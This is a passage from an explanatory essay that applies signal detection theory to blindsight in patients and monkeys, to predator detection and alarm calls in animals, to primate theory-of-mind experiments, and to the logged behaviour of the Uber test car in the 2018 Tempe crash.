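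All of these figures describe what the researchers call a "super subject", made by pooling one answer from each person. Pooling makes it possible to calculate d′ and c, but it hides how the information is distributed across people. The 63.6% in Experiment 1 could mean that every denier had a little information about the line's position. It could also mean that 27% of them knew the side and the others guessed, since half of the remaining 73% would be right by luck. A wrong answer also doesn't show that a person saw nothing. They may have pressed the wrong button, forgotten the line before the question, or taken in its color but not its position.

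Nartker and colleagues think that the people who denied seeing the objects probably had some degraded awareness of them, because a deliberate judgment about an object's features is normally evidence of conscious perception. They call this claim tentative and accept that the information might have been unconscious, as most researchers believe it is in blindsight.

### Blindsight and the strict criterion

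Damage to the primary visual cortex (V1), where most visual signals enter the cortex, leaves people blind in the corresponding part of their visual field. Some of these patients can still respond to things there, an ability known as blindsight. *Visual perception from the perspective of a representational, non-reductionistic, level-dependent account* describes an early study of a patient called D.B., who had to guess where a light had flashed. His eye movements matched its position only weakly, but his finger reaches matched it very clearly, especially for larger lights. He could also tell an X from an O, and horizontal lines from vertical ones, well above chance.

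The most studied patient is G.Y., who lost nearly all of V1 in his left hemisphere after a traffic accident at age eight. He says he has lost all the vision to his right, and as a boy he used to walk into lampposts. Yet in some tests he can tell almost without error which way an unseen object is moving.

Some researchers have suggested that such patients rely on surviving islands of V1. Weiskrantz, in *Blindsight revisited*, considers this unlikely given later work, though nobody has carefully mapped D.B.'s damage, because surgeons left metal clips in his brain. Forced choice alone does not create the effect. In *Pulvinar Lesions Disrupt Fear-Related Implicit Visual Processing in Hemianopic Patients*, twelve people blind in half their visual field scored between 44% and 55% on four forced-choice tasks, and none differed reliably from chance.

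A harder objection to answer is that blindsight might be poor but ordinary vision combined with a very strict criterion. Suppose a patient has a d′ of 2 for a spot of light and a c of 2, which puts the cutoff at k = c + d′/2 = 3. If a doctor asks whether there is a light, the patient's rates will be

H = Φ(2 − 3) = 16% and F = Φ(−3) = 0.1%.

The patient will deny seeing five out of six lights and almost never report one that isn't there. If the doctor instead presents the light in one of two intervals and asks which one contained it, the cutoff no longer matters, and the patient will be right Φ(2/√2) = 92% of the time. The same signal would make the patient appear blind in the first test and sighted in the second.

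A criterion this strict is realistic. In *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision*, Phillips cites measurements by Paul Azzopardi and Alan Cowey that put G.Y.'s criterion, c, at about 2 in yes/no tests and about 0 in forced choice.

### Comparing sensitivity between the tasks

If a strict criterion for saying "yes" fully explained G.Y.'s denials, d′ should be the same in yes/no and forced-choice tests once the forced-choice scores are adjusted by the usual factor of √2. Azzopardi and Cowey tested this with static targets in *Is blindsight like normal, near-threshold vision?* (1997). G.Y. was more sensitive in forced choice than in the yes/no task, whereas people with normal vision showed no such difference. A year later, they found that G.Y. showed no difference for moving targets either. A strict criterion can therefore account for G.Y.'s denials of seeing moving targets, but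 it leaves part of the gap between the two tests unexplained for static ones.

Yoshida and Isa (2015), in *Signal detection analysis of blindsight in monkeys*, made the same comparison in two macaques after removing V1 from the left side of their brains. An earlier experiment on monkeys had suggested blindsight, but it used different displays for the forced-choice and yes/no tasks and ran them months apart. Yoshida and Isa used identical spots of light for both tasks, in the same sessions. In the forced-choice task, a spot appeared in an upper or a lower position, and the monkey earned juice by looking at it. In the yes/no task, some trials had no spot, and the monkey then earned juice by keeping its eyes on the center of the screen for 700 milliseconds. An eye movement to either position counted as "yes".

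Forced-choice scores include lucky guesses. If a monkey locates the spot on a share p of trials and guesses on the rest, it will be correct on a share P = p + (1 − p)/2 of all trials, so p = 2P − 1. Yoshida and Isa used this formula to predict how often the monkeys should find the spot in the yes/no task. As a control, they showed very faint spots on the side with normal vision.

| | Forced choice, correct | Yes/no hits, predicted | Yes/no hits, observed |
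|---|---|---|---|
| Monkey T, damaged side | 93.8% | 87.6% | 50.6% |
| Monkey A, damaged side | 92.4% | 84.8% | 58.3% |
| Monkey T, faint spots on intact side | 83.3% | 66.6% | 70.0% |
| Monkey A, faint spots on intact side | 91.2% | 82.4% | 83.9% |

On the damaged side, both monkeys missed many spots that they could locate when they had to choose. With faint spots on the intact side, they did about as well as predicted, so difficulty seeing a stimulus does not by itself produce the gap.

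These percentages don't rule out a strict criterion. A forced-choice score of 93.8% corresponds to a d′ of about 2.2, and a monkey with that sensitivity would have a hit rate of 51% in the yes/no task if it moved its eyes on only 1.5% of the empty trials. Yoshida and Isa therefore varied the share of trials that contained a spot, which made the monkeys more or less ready to move their eyes. Each share gave a different pair of hit and false-alarm rates, and a curve fitted to these pairs gave a measure of sensitivity that does not assume equal spreads. For the damaged side, both monkeys' sensitivity was still clearly lower in the yes/no task than in forced choice. For the faint spots, sensitivity did not differ significantly between the tasks.

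The researchers also ruled out some simpler explanations. Nearly all the monkeys' eye movements began within 350 milliseconds, so they were not running out of time. The monkeys could not find a target placed in the natural blind spot of their intact field, so they were not using light scattered onto the healthy part of the retina.

### A criterion that moves

Phillips accepts the measurements from G.Y. but thinks that a single conscious signal could have produced them. His explanation, which Azzopardi and Cowey themselves proposed in 2001, is that G.Y.'s criterion for static targets wanders from trial to trial. Suppose the cutoff is k plus a random amount e with standard deviation s. G.Y. says yes when the evidence x exceeds k + e, which is the same as x − e exceeding k. The quantity x − e has a standard deviation of √(1 + s²) instead of 1, so the yes/no test will give

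measured d′ = d′/√(1 + s²).

With a true d′ of 2 and s = 1, the yes/no test gives 1.41. Forced choice still gives 2, because G.Y. only has to compare the two intervals. Azzopardi and Cowey found that G.Y.'s answers depended on earlier trials in a way that fits a wandering criterion. The same explanation could apply to the monkeys. Yoshida and Isa's curves correct for a strict or lenient criterion, but would not correct for one that moves within a block of trials.

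Phillips also questions the factor of √2, which some experiments on normal vision have failed to confirm. Michel and Lau, in *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?*, reply that those experiments may have failed because they wrongly assumed equal spreads. When Azzopardi and Cowey fitted full curves, the factor held for G.Y.'s intact field and for moving targets in his blind field, so its failure for static targets there needs a specific explanation.

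Michel and Lau allow that G.Y.'s criterion may shift, but they think a lack of awareness would be the cause. People normally say yes when they see something, so what they see keeps their criterion steady. A patient who sees nothing has to invent a rule for when to say yes and may keep changing it. Phillips suggests instead that patients have too little past experience of vision in the blind field to hold a criterion steady. Michel and Lau object that this lack of experience should affect judgments about moving targets too. They concede that patients might have more experience of motion than of static things, but say there is no evidence for it. Both explanations predict lower sensitivity in the yes/no task, so comparing the tasks cannot show which is right.

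In a related account from 2012, Ko and Lau proposed that the damage weakens the visual signal but leaves the patient's criterion where it was. A healthy observer with a d′ of 6 would have a neutral cutoff at 3. If damage reduced d′ to 2 and the cutoff stayed at 3, c would rise from 0 to 2, as in the patient who denies five lights out of six. Ko and Lau attribute the misplaced criterion to a poor ability to judge how good one's own perception is (poor metacognition), and they connect this with the loss of conscious vision.

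The model explains the reports well, but the step from reports to experience is an extra assumption. *Deflating inflation* (2019) points out that Ko and Lau assume without argument that criterion and confidence measure visual experience. Phillips had used much the same idea to reach the opposite conclusion in Phillips and Block, *Debate on Unconscious Perception*. He suggested that patients may have trouble adjusting a criterion that suited their earlier vision, and therefore under-report what they consciously see.

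### Is the criterion perceptual?

As Witt and colleagues pointed out with the Müller-Lyer illusion, a shift in the measured criterion, c, may come from how things look or from how people choose to answer. Michel and Lau think that blindsight involves a strict perceptual criterion, a level that activity in the visual system must reach before the person has any experience. Brain cells that respond to elephants sometimes fire when there is no elephant, yet people do not hallucinate elephants, so some visual activity plausibly produces no experience, whatever the person decides to say. Michel and Lau also cite an experiment in which researchers altered V1 activity in mice and shifted the measured criterion, with little effect on sensitivity. The activity changed unpredictably from one presentation to the next, probably too quickly for the mice to have adjusted how they chose to respond.

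Phillips doubts that we need two criteria. An account with one conscious signal and one response criterion is simpler, and he thinks it fits the evidence from patients at least as well. Michel and Lau answer that if every effect on the criterion counts by definition as a mere reporting effect, no experiment could show that awareness differs between two conditions with equal sensitivity.

A study of healthy people led to a similar dispute. Hakwan Lau and Richard Passingham (2006) briefly showed people a square or a diamond, followed by a second figure that partly masked it. People identified the shape equally accurately at two delays, but they less often reported seeing it at the shorter one. Other researchers repeated the study with a four-point confidence scale and found that the difference vanished if they counted every rating above the lowest as "seen". Peters, Ro and Lau reply with an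 analogy about body weight in *Who's afraid of response bias?* (2016). If "overweight" means more than 200 pounds, the United States will probably have a larger share of overweight people than Hong Kong. If it means more than 50 pounds, or more than 600, the difference will almost disappear, even though nobody's weight has changed.

Peters and colleagues are right that an effect can depend on the criterion and still be real, but the analogy doesn't show that this effect was a difference in awareness. Phillips favors the explanation that, at the shorter delay, the shape and the mask fuse into one blended image. People can work out the shape from the blend but are reluctant to say they saw it. On that view, they are conscious of something at both delays, but it looks different.

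### Seeing, being aware and guessing

Phillips's best evidence is that patients respond differently when the question is worded differently. Researchers flashed a bright white stimulus at various places in G.Y.'s blind field and asked him to press a button when he saw something. He hardly pressed at all, except near the center of his vision, where some of V1 survives. When they asked him to press when he was "aware" of something, he responded across large parts of the field. Another patient, E.Y., showed the same change. A faint and strange kind of vision that patients hesitate to call seeing would explain this pattern much more easily than a complete loss of awareness would.

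Michel and Lau agree that G.Y. is sometimes aware that something has happened, but they think this awareness is too vague to explain what he can do. A feeling that something is there would not tell him whether a line is horizontal or vertical. Patients might also learn to notice side effects of visual processing, such as their own eye movements, and infer from these that something has appeared. In one study that Phillips cites, a patient reported awareness on more than half the trials but was at chance in four of the five tasks. If conscious vision were guiding the answers, performance should improve with awareness.

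Persaud and others (2011) weakened the stimuli in G.Y.'s intact field until he did equally well on both sides. He still reported awareness on 43% of trials on the intact side and only 3% on the blind side. Phillips does not think that equal scores imply equal vision. A color-blind driver can recognize a stop light by its position, and someone who cannot recognize shapes can recognize it by its color. They will give the same answers, but the light looks different to them. G.Y.'s experiences in the two fields could likewise differ, and he could be using a stricter criterion for reporting awareness in the less familiar one. Michel and Lau object that people with normal vision find it hard to use very different criteria for different places, and that G.Y. bet on his answers just as readily on both sides. But his high bets matched his correct answers less well on the blind side, so he seems to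 have known that he was doing well overall without being able to tell which answers were right.

In another test, G.Y. had to choose the place where a striped pattern had *not* appeared. Someone who consciously sees the pattern should find this easy. *The nature of blindsight* (2022) reports that he performed at chance and presents this as a sign that the information is unconscious. Phillips reports that when the pattern had high contrast, G.Y. wrongly chose its location 62% of the time, almost as often as when he was supposed to choose it (64%). Phillips suggests that G.Y. kept picking the place with the stronger signal unless he was sure he had seen the pattern, and then switched. With a very strict criterion for "seen", he would hardly ever switch, so this test depends on the criterion too.

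Patients also rarely act on things in the blind field unless someone prompts them. Many researchers take this as further evidence that blindsight is unconscious. Phillips replies that patients who use a strict criterion for saying that something is there may also use a strict criterion for acting on it. He adds that T.N., a patient who is blind on both sides, reportedly walked down a corridor unaided and steered around obstacles.

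The philosopher Ned Block believes in unconscious perception but does not rest his case on blindsight, because brain damage makes responses hard to interpret. He and Phillips debate a method that works on healthy people, in which a rapidly changing colored pattern shown to one eye can hide a picture shown to the other for several seconds. When the method works, people cannot say better than chance which picture it was, and they give the lowest confidence rating on almost every trial. Yet if the experimenters pair a hidden face with an electric shock, the face starts to change the skin's electrical conductance. This reverses the pattern in blindsight, since forced choice reveals no perception but another response shows that the visual system registered the face. The evidence avoids the problem of a strict criterion, but Phillips objects that a skin response comes from the autonomic nervous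 system, which controls involuntary functions such as sweating, and does not show that the *person* perceived the face.

G.Y. could not score well above chance in a forced-choice test unless information about the target reached whatever selects his answers. This is a stronger conclusion than that his eyes carried the information, because he used it in a deliberate choice, and his denials do not weaken it. But picking the stronger of two signals works the same way whether or not an experience comes with it, so even a perfect score would not show that he was aware of the target.

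### Monkeys cannot say what they saw

Yoshida and Isa conclude that their monkeys resemble G.Y., but the two yes/no tasks are not quite equivalent. G.Y. is describing his experience when he says no, whereas a monkey that keeps its eyes on the center of the screen is making a choice that may earn juice. It might make that choice whether or not it saw the spot.

The biases also differ, with G.Y. leaning toward "no". On the damaged side, the monkeys leaned toward moving their eyes, which counted as "yes", although one monkey's bias fell just short of significance. Yoshida and Isa note that G.Y.'s bias disappeared in a task closer to the monkeys', in which he had to say yes if he saw something and otherwise guess whether it was there. Because the monkeys leaned toward "yes", a reluctance to report is a poor explanation for their misses. Their bias may have come from the design, however, since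 one answer required an eye movement and the other required keeping still.

The monkeys' sensitivity in the yes/no task was reduced but well above zero, and Yoshida and Isa offer two interpretations. The monkeys may have guessed above chance without any awareness of the spot, or they may have had the bare feeling that something was happening, which some human patients describe even though they see no shape or color. Yoshida and Isa say they cannot decide between these from the monkeys' behavior, so they turn to the human evidence. G.Y. showed the gap between tasks only for static targets, while patients tend to report the feeling for moving ones. The monkeys' spots were static, so Yoshida and Isa suggest that the monkeys may have had no awareness of them at all. That inference relies on human patients' reports of their experience, which Phillips thinks a strict criterion distorts.

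## Animals that detect predators

An animal that notices a predator often stays where it is. Running away means losing food or a chance to mate, so the animal may do better to keep still and watch. Its failure to flee is therefore weak evidence that it has detected nothing. These animals, like the monkeys with blindsight, can't describe what they perceive, so biologists looking for better evidence have recorded heart rates, played alarm calls in forests and pulled sticks up tree trunks.

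### Why prey animals wait

Ydenberg and Dill's 1986 model treats escape as an economic decision. An animal that stays risks capture, and the risk rises as the predator comes closer. If it runs, it gives up what it was doing, such as finding food or courting a mate (Cooper, 2015). The animal should flee when the danger of staying matches the loss from leaving, because it gains by waiting while the predator is farther away.

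Suppose a squirrel's expected loss from staying is 120/x units when the predator is x meters away, and it loses 4 units by abandoning its food. It should run when 120/x = 4, at 30 meters. If the food is twice as good, the squirrel loses 8 units by leaving and should run at 15 meters. It may have noticed the predator at 50 meters in both cases.

An animal's flight initiation distance is how far away a predator is when the animal runs. Its alert distance is how far away the predator is when the animal visibly starts paying attention, for example by raising its head. Someone who records only flight cannot tell a squirrel that noticed the predator at 50 meters but waited until 15 meters to run from one that noticed it at 15 meters and ran at once. A squirrel runs at the distance that best balances the risk of capture against the losses from fleeing, or at the distance where it detects the predator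 if that is smaller. Flight distance therefore sets only a lower limit on detection distance. It also resembles the criterion in signal detection theory, because it depends on the consequences of a wrong decision as well as on what the animal perceives.

According to a review by Blumstein (2016), the evidence that animals make this trade-off is very strong. In most of the experiments, a person walks toward the animal and records the distance at which it runs. *Flight initiation distance is differentially sensitive to the costs of staying* (2009) describes a more elaborate experiment with degus, small South American rodents. The researchers varied the amount of extra food, which changed the cost of leaving, and the distance from the food to the nearest burrow, which changed the risk of staying. The two factors did not affect flight distance equally.

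An animal that flees later when the food is better has probably decided to wait, since its eyesight has not changed, but it may also have noticed the predator later because its head was down while feeding. Researchers therefore need to record when the animal becomes alert as well as when it flees. Cooper and Blumstein (2014) discuss the "flush early" hypothesis, which holds that prey flee soon after noticing a predator because watching it takes attention, may be physically stressful, and may make the predator seem more dangerous the longer it keeps coming. If the hypothesis is right, early flight is some evidence of early detection, but late flight could still reflect either late detection or a decision to wait.

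### Heart rates

An animal may also detect an approaching person before it looks alert. *Coping with continuous human disturbance in the wild* describes tests in a colony of king penguins. The penguins' heart rates began to rise when a person on foot was about 20 to 25 meters away, but the birds did not look alert until the person was within 10 meters. These distances are approximate because they come from preliminary tests and unpublished data.

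Another study of nesting penguins, *Heart rate responses provide an objective evaluation of human disturbance stimuli*, found that a person who came within two meters of the nest roughly doubled a penguin's heart rate from its resting level of 77 beats per minute. The penguins took eight minutes on average to recover. In one case, three tourists, unaware of a penguin nesting about 10 meters away, sat and talked for more than half an hour. The penguin could not see them, but its heart rate stayed high the whole time, rising further when the voices got louder or higher and partly recovering when the conversation paused.

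The penguin must have heard the tourists, since its heart rate changed with their voices. But the measurements don't show that it took them for predators, because a sudden noise can also speed up the heart.

Heart rate can also fail to reflect danger. In *A colonial-nesting seabird shows limited heart rate responses to natural variation*, nesting eider ducks had faster heart rates when polar bears were present, but the rates did not rise noticeably further when the bears came close. Some of the bears were 12 to 18.5 meters away, and eiders have left their nests when foraging bears were 1 to 26 meters away. The researchers suggest that the eiders may not have perceived the full risk. But heart rate is a response, and the lack of a further rise is as ambiguous as a bird staying on its nest, because the eiders could also have judged the risk well without their heart rates following that judgment.

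### Which predator?

Vervet monkeys give different alarm calls for different predators. In 1980, Robert Seyfarth and others played recordings of these calls to wild vervets when no predator was around, and the vervets responded to each call with the escape behavior suited to that predator. They may have understood which predator the call signaled, or they may have responded only to its sound.

Zuberbühler, Cheney and Seyfarth (1999), in *Conceptual semantics in a nonhuman primate*, separated these explanations in an experiment on wild Diana monkeys in West Africa. The experiment relied on the fact that Diana monkeys call loudly when they first hear a leopard growl but hardly respond if they hear growls again from the same place, probably because further calling is no longer worth the risk. The first calls have already warned the other monkeys and the leopard, and more noise might attract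 chimpanzees, which also hunt monkeys.

The researchers played one sound, waited five minutes and then played a predator's call. If the monkeys were responding only to the sounds themselves, a male's leopard alarm should not have prepared them for a leopard's growls, which sound quite different. If they were responding to the predator that the alarm signaled, they should already have known about the leopard and stayed fairly quiet when they heard the growls. The table covers the test with growls, but the researchers also ran one with eagle shrieks.

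| First sound | Five minutes later | Predicted if only the sound matters | Predicted if the predator matters | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leopard growls | Leopard growls | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| Male's leopard alarm | Leopard growls | Strong | Weak | Weak |
| Male's eagle alarm | Leopard growls | Strong | Strong | Strong |

The monkeys that had heard a leopard alarm responded weakly to the growls. Those that had heard an eagle alarm responded strongly, so the first group were not just tired of calling or used to loud noises. Their weak response is therefore evidence that they already had the information. Bonobos behave similarly. *Conspecific alarm calls, but not food-associated calls* (Lahiff, Clay and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which fewer bonobos startled at a model viper if they had first heard alarm calls.

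The result also holds for another species' alarms. In *Interspecies semantic communication in two forest primates*, Zuberbühler used the calls of Campbell's monkeys, which often travel with Diana monkeys. Twelve Diana groups heard a Campbell's eagle alarm and then eagle shrieks, and seven heard a leopard alarm and then eagle shrieks. The groups that had heard the leopard alarm gave more eagle calls. The test statistic implies that if every group in one condition were compared with every group in the other, the group that heard the mismatched alarm would have called more in 75% of the pairs. For leopard growls, the figure was 80%. The differences are sizable, but the conditions overlap. Each score combines the calls of several females and their young, so it does not show what any individual knew. The study also used only a few recordings.

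*Referential labelling in Diana monkeys* tested whether the monkeys' alarm calls indicate how urgent the danger is or which predator it comes from. It played eagle and leopard sounds from a hidden speaker that was near or far, and above or below the monkeys. Their calls depended on which predator they heard, regardless of its distance or direction. This is good evidence that some state in the caller distinguishes the two predators. Arnold and Bar-On (2020) point out that it is largely unknown how far anything like a concept of the predator is involved in producing a call.

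### A stick that moves like a snake

Japanese tits are small songbirds that give a harsh "jar" call only when they meet a snake. Their response to hearing the call depends on where they are. According to *Assessment of predation risk through referential communication in incubating birds*, females sitting on eggs immediately left the nest box when they heard it, then looked at the ground. When they heard the alarm call for other predators, such as crows and martens, they looked out of the entrance and most stayed inside. This makes sense because snakes can get into the boxes, but crows and martens cannot.

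In *シジュウカラ，仲間の声から「ヘビ」をイメージ！*, Suzuki (2018) asked whether the snake call brings a snake to mind before the bird has seen one. Suzuki attracted a tit by playing calls from a speaker, then pulled a 20 cm stick on a string so that it moved up a tree trunk or along the ground like a snake. In a control condition, the stick swung from side to side in a low bush. Suzuki tested 12 birds in each condition, and the table shows how many approached the stick.

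| Movement of the stick | Snake call | General alarm call | Call to gather |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up a trunk | 11 | 1 | 2 |
| Along the ground | 10 | 0 | not tested |
| Swinging in a bush | 1 | 0 | not tested |

Tits rarely approached the stick after the general alarm call, which suggests that they don't investigate moving objects after just any alarm. They also rarely approached the swinging stick after the snake call, which suggests that the call doesn't make them curious about everything that moves. Where the birds look doesn't seem to explain the difference either. Tits look down when they hear the snake call and scan horizontally when they hear the general alarm, so they might miss a stick on the ground after the general alarm. But a bird scanning horizontally should easily see a stick climbing a trunk, and only one of the 12 that heard the general alarm approached it.

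Suzuki concludes that the call evokes a visual image of a snake and that the birds briefly mistake the stick for one, much as a hiker who hears "Bear!" might be startled by a black backpack. When tits meet a real snake, they approach it and spread their wings and tails, but they did not spread them at the stick. *Visualizing danger from songbird warning calls* (2018) quotes Suzuki's suggestion that they realized their mistake when they got close. If so, the birds had a wrong representation and then corrected it. But they may instead have approached to find out what the stick was, without ever taking it for a snake.

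The experiment also doesn't show whether the call changed what the birds saw or how they responded to it. After the snake call, 11 of 12 approached the stick on the trunk and 1 of 12 approached the swinging one (d′ = 2.8), so they clearly distinguished the two movements. After the general alarm, they approached almost nothing. They may have failed to notice the snake-like movement, or they may have noticed it equally well but had no reason to go closer. A strict criterion for approaching would produce the same numbers as poor detection.

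We also do not know how detailed the supposed image is. The birds may only have been ready to respond to anything long that moved like a snake. A published comment on the experiment proposed using a realistic model snake and changing its color, size and movement one at a time. If the call evokes a detailed image, tits that have heard it should still respond to a model that lacks one feature, while tits that have not heard it should be less likely to respond.

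### Associations and frightening sounds

Owren, Rendall and Ryan (2010), in *Redefining animal signaling*, reject the idea that alarm calls work like words. They had argued in 2009 that "information" is a metaphor borrowed from human language and that calls are better understood by how they influence listeners. An animal need not think of a leopard to be startled by a harsh sound or to learn that a particular sound comes before a particular danger.

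When researchers played the raptor alarms of sifakas, a kind of lemur, to captive ring-tailed lemurs that had never heard them, the lemurs looked at the sky. They could not have learned what the calls meant, so they were probably responding to something in the sound that both species' alarms share. *Unlearned adaptive responses to heterospecific referential alarm calls in two bird species* explains that unlearned responses are hard to identify because most experiments use adult animals, which have had plenty of time to learn which calls go with which predators.

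Coal tits also approach snake-like sticks after hearing Japanese tits' snake calls. Shared sounds don't fully explain this, because Kyoto University's *How do birds understand 'foreign' calls?* (2020) describes the two species' calls as vastly different. General arousal cannot explain the Diana monkeys' behavior, because eagle and leopard alarms both excite them, but only the alarm for that predator weakened their response to it.

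Learned association is harder to rule out. Zuberbühler (2000) lists it, along with specialized learning programs and causal reasoning, as a way Diana monkeys could have learned what causes the sounds they hear. But an association can produce a representation. A monkey that has learned to associate a certain call with leopards has an internal state that carries information about leopards and affects how it behaves. When the call comes from a loudspeaker, that state is wrong. The state therefore meets the three conditions for a representation, however the monkey acquired it.

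It is less clear whether the state represents a leopard, danger on the ground or the caller's fear. Lahiff and colleagues tried to separate the caller's fear from the predator itself by testing Kanzi, a bonobo who had used a board of visual symbols for four decades. Kanzi heard a bonobo call and then chose one of three symbols on a touchscreen. After alarm calls, he chose "scare" in 46 of 48 trials and "snake" in 29 of another 48, when guessing would have given 16 in each set. He received no reward or feedback on these trials.

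Lahiff and colleagues conclude that the calls made Kanzi think of both the caller's fear and a snake. The results for "scare" are convincing, but those for "snake" could have a simpler explanation, which is that the call only made Kanzi think of something frightening. "Snake" would still have been his best choice, because it never appeared in the same trial as "scare" and the alternatives were harmless things such as a balloon, a key or grooming. Thunder, fireworks or airplanes had alarmed some of the recorded bonobos. A better test would offer "snake" alongside other frightening things.

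An eye-tracking study compared how chimpanzees respond to alarm calls and to screams, which chimpanzees also give when highly aroused. The chimpanzees looked more at videos of snakes when they heard alarm calls, but not screams. This counts against arousal as the whole explanation. But the snakes were on the screen while the calls played, so the calls may have directed the chimpanzees' attention to a visible snake even if they can't make chimpanzees think of a snake that isn't in view.

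### Rules about what animals can observe

Research on whether chimpanzees know what others see has led to a more general objection. In 2000, Brian Hare and others reported experiments in which a low-ranking chimpanzee competed for food with a dominant one. Both could see one piece of food, but a barrier hid another piece from the dominant chimpanzee. The low-ranking chimpanzees tended to go for the hidden piece, as if they knew that the dominant one could not see it.

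Daniel Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk argued in 2003 that results like this cannot show that chimpanzees think about seeing. A chimpanzee cannot observe what another one sees. It has to infer this from something it can observe, such as a barrier between the other's face and the food. Call the observable situation o, the mental state that the chimpanzee attributes m, and its own behavior b. If it infers m from o and acts on m, then

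m = f(o) and b = g(m), so b = g(f(o)).

A rule that goes directly from observable cues (o) to behavior (b) makes exactly the same predictions. Here, the rule could be "take food that has a barrier between it and the dominant animal's face". Testing more situations of the same kind will not help, because each one also contains observable cues that a rule could use.

The objection resembles the problem of cues that accompany hazards, but it is harder to answer. Experimenters can separate darkness from danger by filming hazards at noon, but a chimpanzee can work out what another animal sees only from observable signs, so experimenters cannot remove them all.

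One reply, associated with Andrew Whiten, is that assuming a mental state can make the explanation simpler. Suppose ten cues indicate that a rival can see the food, and each affects the same ten kinds of behavior. Direct rules would need 100 links. If all the cues feed into one intermediate state, which then affects all the behavior, 20 links are enough. But behavior alone does not show that an animal's brain uses the simpler arrangement. Even if it does, the intermediate state might stand for something other than seeing, such as an unobstructed line between a face and the food.

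This last difficulty is much less serious for predators, because nobody needs to show that the monkey is thinking about another animal's mind. If a leopard's growls, a male Diana monkey's alarm and a Campbell's monkey's alarm all put a monkey into the same state, and that state affects several kinds of behavior, the state is a good candidate for a representation of a leopard. Separate rules for each sound could still produce the same behavior, so the argument from simplicity makes a shared state more plausible but does not prove it.

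### The barrier test

Povinelli and Vonk proposed an experiment to get around their own objection, building on an earlier suggestion by Cecilia Heyes. A chimpanzee first tries on two visors of different colors. Both look opaque from the outside, but it can see through only one of them when wearing it. It then meets two people, each wearing one of the visors, and can beg for food from either. Since it has never watched anyone else wear the visors, it has had no chance to learn how people behave when wearing each one. If it begs from the person who can see, it must be using what it learned from wearing the visors itself.

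Katja Karg and others published a version of this test in 2015. Chimpanzees learned that they could see through one object but not another, although both looked opaque when a human later used them. The chimpanzees used what they had learned when competing for food, but not in a test of whether they would follow the human's gaze. The failure in the gaze test may mean that the ability is limited, or only that chimpanzees have little reason to follow a person's gaze when there is nothing to win.

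In 2019, Fumihiro Kano and others gave apes experience with a barrier that looked opaque from a distance. Some apes discovered up close that they could see through it, while others had a version that was opaque up close too. An eye tracker then recorded where the apes looked as they watched a film in which an actor went behind the barrier while someone moved an object and took it away. When the actor came back to look for the object, the apes that knew the barrier as opaque tended to look toward the place where he had last seen it. The others did not, which makes sense if they thought he had watched it being removed. Both groups saw the same film, so a rule based only on what it showed could not explain the difference.

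Ravens passed a related test in a 2016 study by Thomas Bugnyar and others. They first learned to look through a peephole into the next room. Later, while hiding food, they heard recordings of another raven from behind the wall. They hid the food as they did when a rival was visibly watching if the peephole was open, and as they did in private if it was closed. No other raven was there, so they could not have been reacting to its gaze or posture.

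These experiments count strongly against rules based only on what the animal sees others do, but they don't exclude rules learned from its own behavior. Kristin Andrews points out that a chimpanzee wearing an opaque visor learns both that it cannot see and that it cannot do certain things. It could then expect anyone else wearing the visor to be unable to do those things, without thinking about what they see. Robert Lurz objects that the chimpanzee might learn only which barriers block a line of gaze. Either way, the animal applies something it learned from its own case to another individual, which is more than following a fixed cue. Researchers still dispute whether that amounts to understanding that others see.

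A similar design could test whether monkeys represent a predator. Researchers could pair a new sound with the sight of a model leopard, never with growls, and later play growls five minutes after the new sound. If the monkeys then responded weakly to the growls, something would have to connect the new sound to leopards and leopards to growls, because the monkeys could not have learned a rule from hearing the two sounds together. The training seems feasible, since New World monkeys have learned to treat new sounds as signs of a predator, and limited observations suggest that they still did so two years later.

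## Driverless cars and vision models that sense a hazard and do not act on it

A driverless car records what its sensors detect and how its software interprets the data, so investigators can check a guess about the car's internal state against a log. In the best-documented case, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, on the evening of March 18, 2018. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published the car's log in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

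### What an observer would have seen in Tempe

The car, a modified Volvo, approached at about 44 mph on a dry road with street lighting. It did not swerve or brake hard, and it hit Herzberg at 39 mph. Its sensors may have missed her in the dark, or they may have detected something that the software did not predict would cross the car's path. The software may instead have calculated that the car was on a collision course and withheld braking, or the brakes may have failed.

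Investigators who went to the site at the same time of night could see considerably farther than the dashboard camera video suggests. Herzberg becomes visible in the video only about two seconds before the impact, which seems to favor the first explanation, but the car also had radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light), both of which work without street lamps.

The drop in speed is misleading too. The car had started slowing for a right turn at the next intersection, but an observer could reasonably take this for a late reaction to Herzberg.

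### What the log rules out

| Seconds before impact | What the software registered | Explanation this rules out |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects an object and the software classifies it as a vehicle | The sensors missed her |
| 5.2 | Unknown object, not moving | |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object, either not moving or traveling along the next lane | The software knew she was crossing and expected to miss her |
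| 2.6 to 2.5 | Bicycle, first not moving, then traveling along the next lane | |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around it | The software registered no obstacle in its lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path; an emergency | The software never recognized the collision course |
| 0.2 | Still an emergency; the car sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | |

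The brakes had not failed either, since investigators found no mechanical defect that could have affected the car's performance.

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a goal that it assigned to objects of that type. Whenever the classification changed, it discarded the earlier positions. With only one position, it could not calculate a speed, so it treated Herzberg as stationary. When it classified her as a vehicle or bicycle for long enough to build up a new history, the assigned goal caused a different error. The software predicted that she would move along the next lane, as vehicles and bicycles normally do, but she was walking across it.

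The software finally recognized an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had defined an emergency as a situation where avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. The software then suppressed braking for one second so that it could check the hazard and the human operator could take over. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. In signal detection terms, the delay made the criterion for hard braking stricter. After that second, the software still did not brake hard, because it was designed to do so only if that could prevent the collision altogether.

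The earlier errors probably mattered more than the delay. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was 243 feet (74 m) away, and steady braking at 2.7 m/s² would have stopped it in time. At 1.2 seconds, it was about 22 m away, based on the logged speeds, and stopping would have required about 8.4 m/s². If the software had started braking then, within Uber's limits, the car would still have hit Herzberg at roughly 30 to 35 mph.

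The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone, and it listed Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor. That finding concerns who should have prevented the crash, so it does not establish what the car internally represented.

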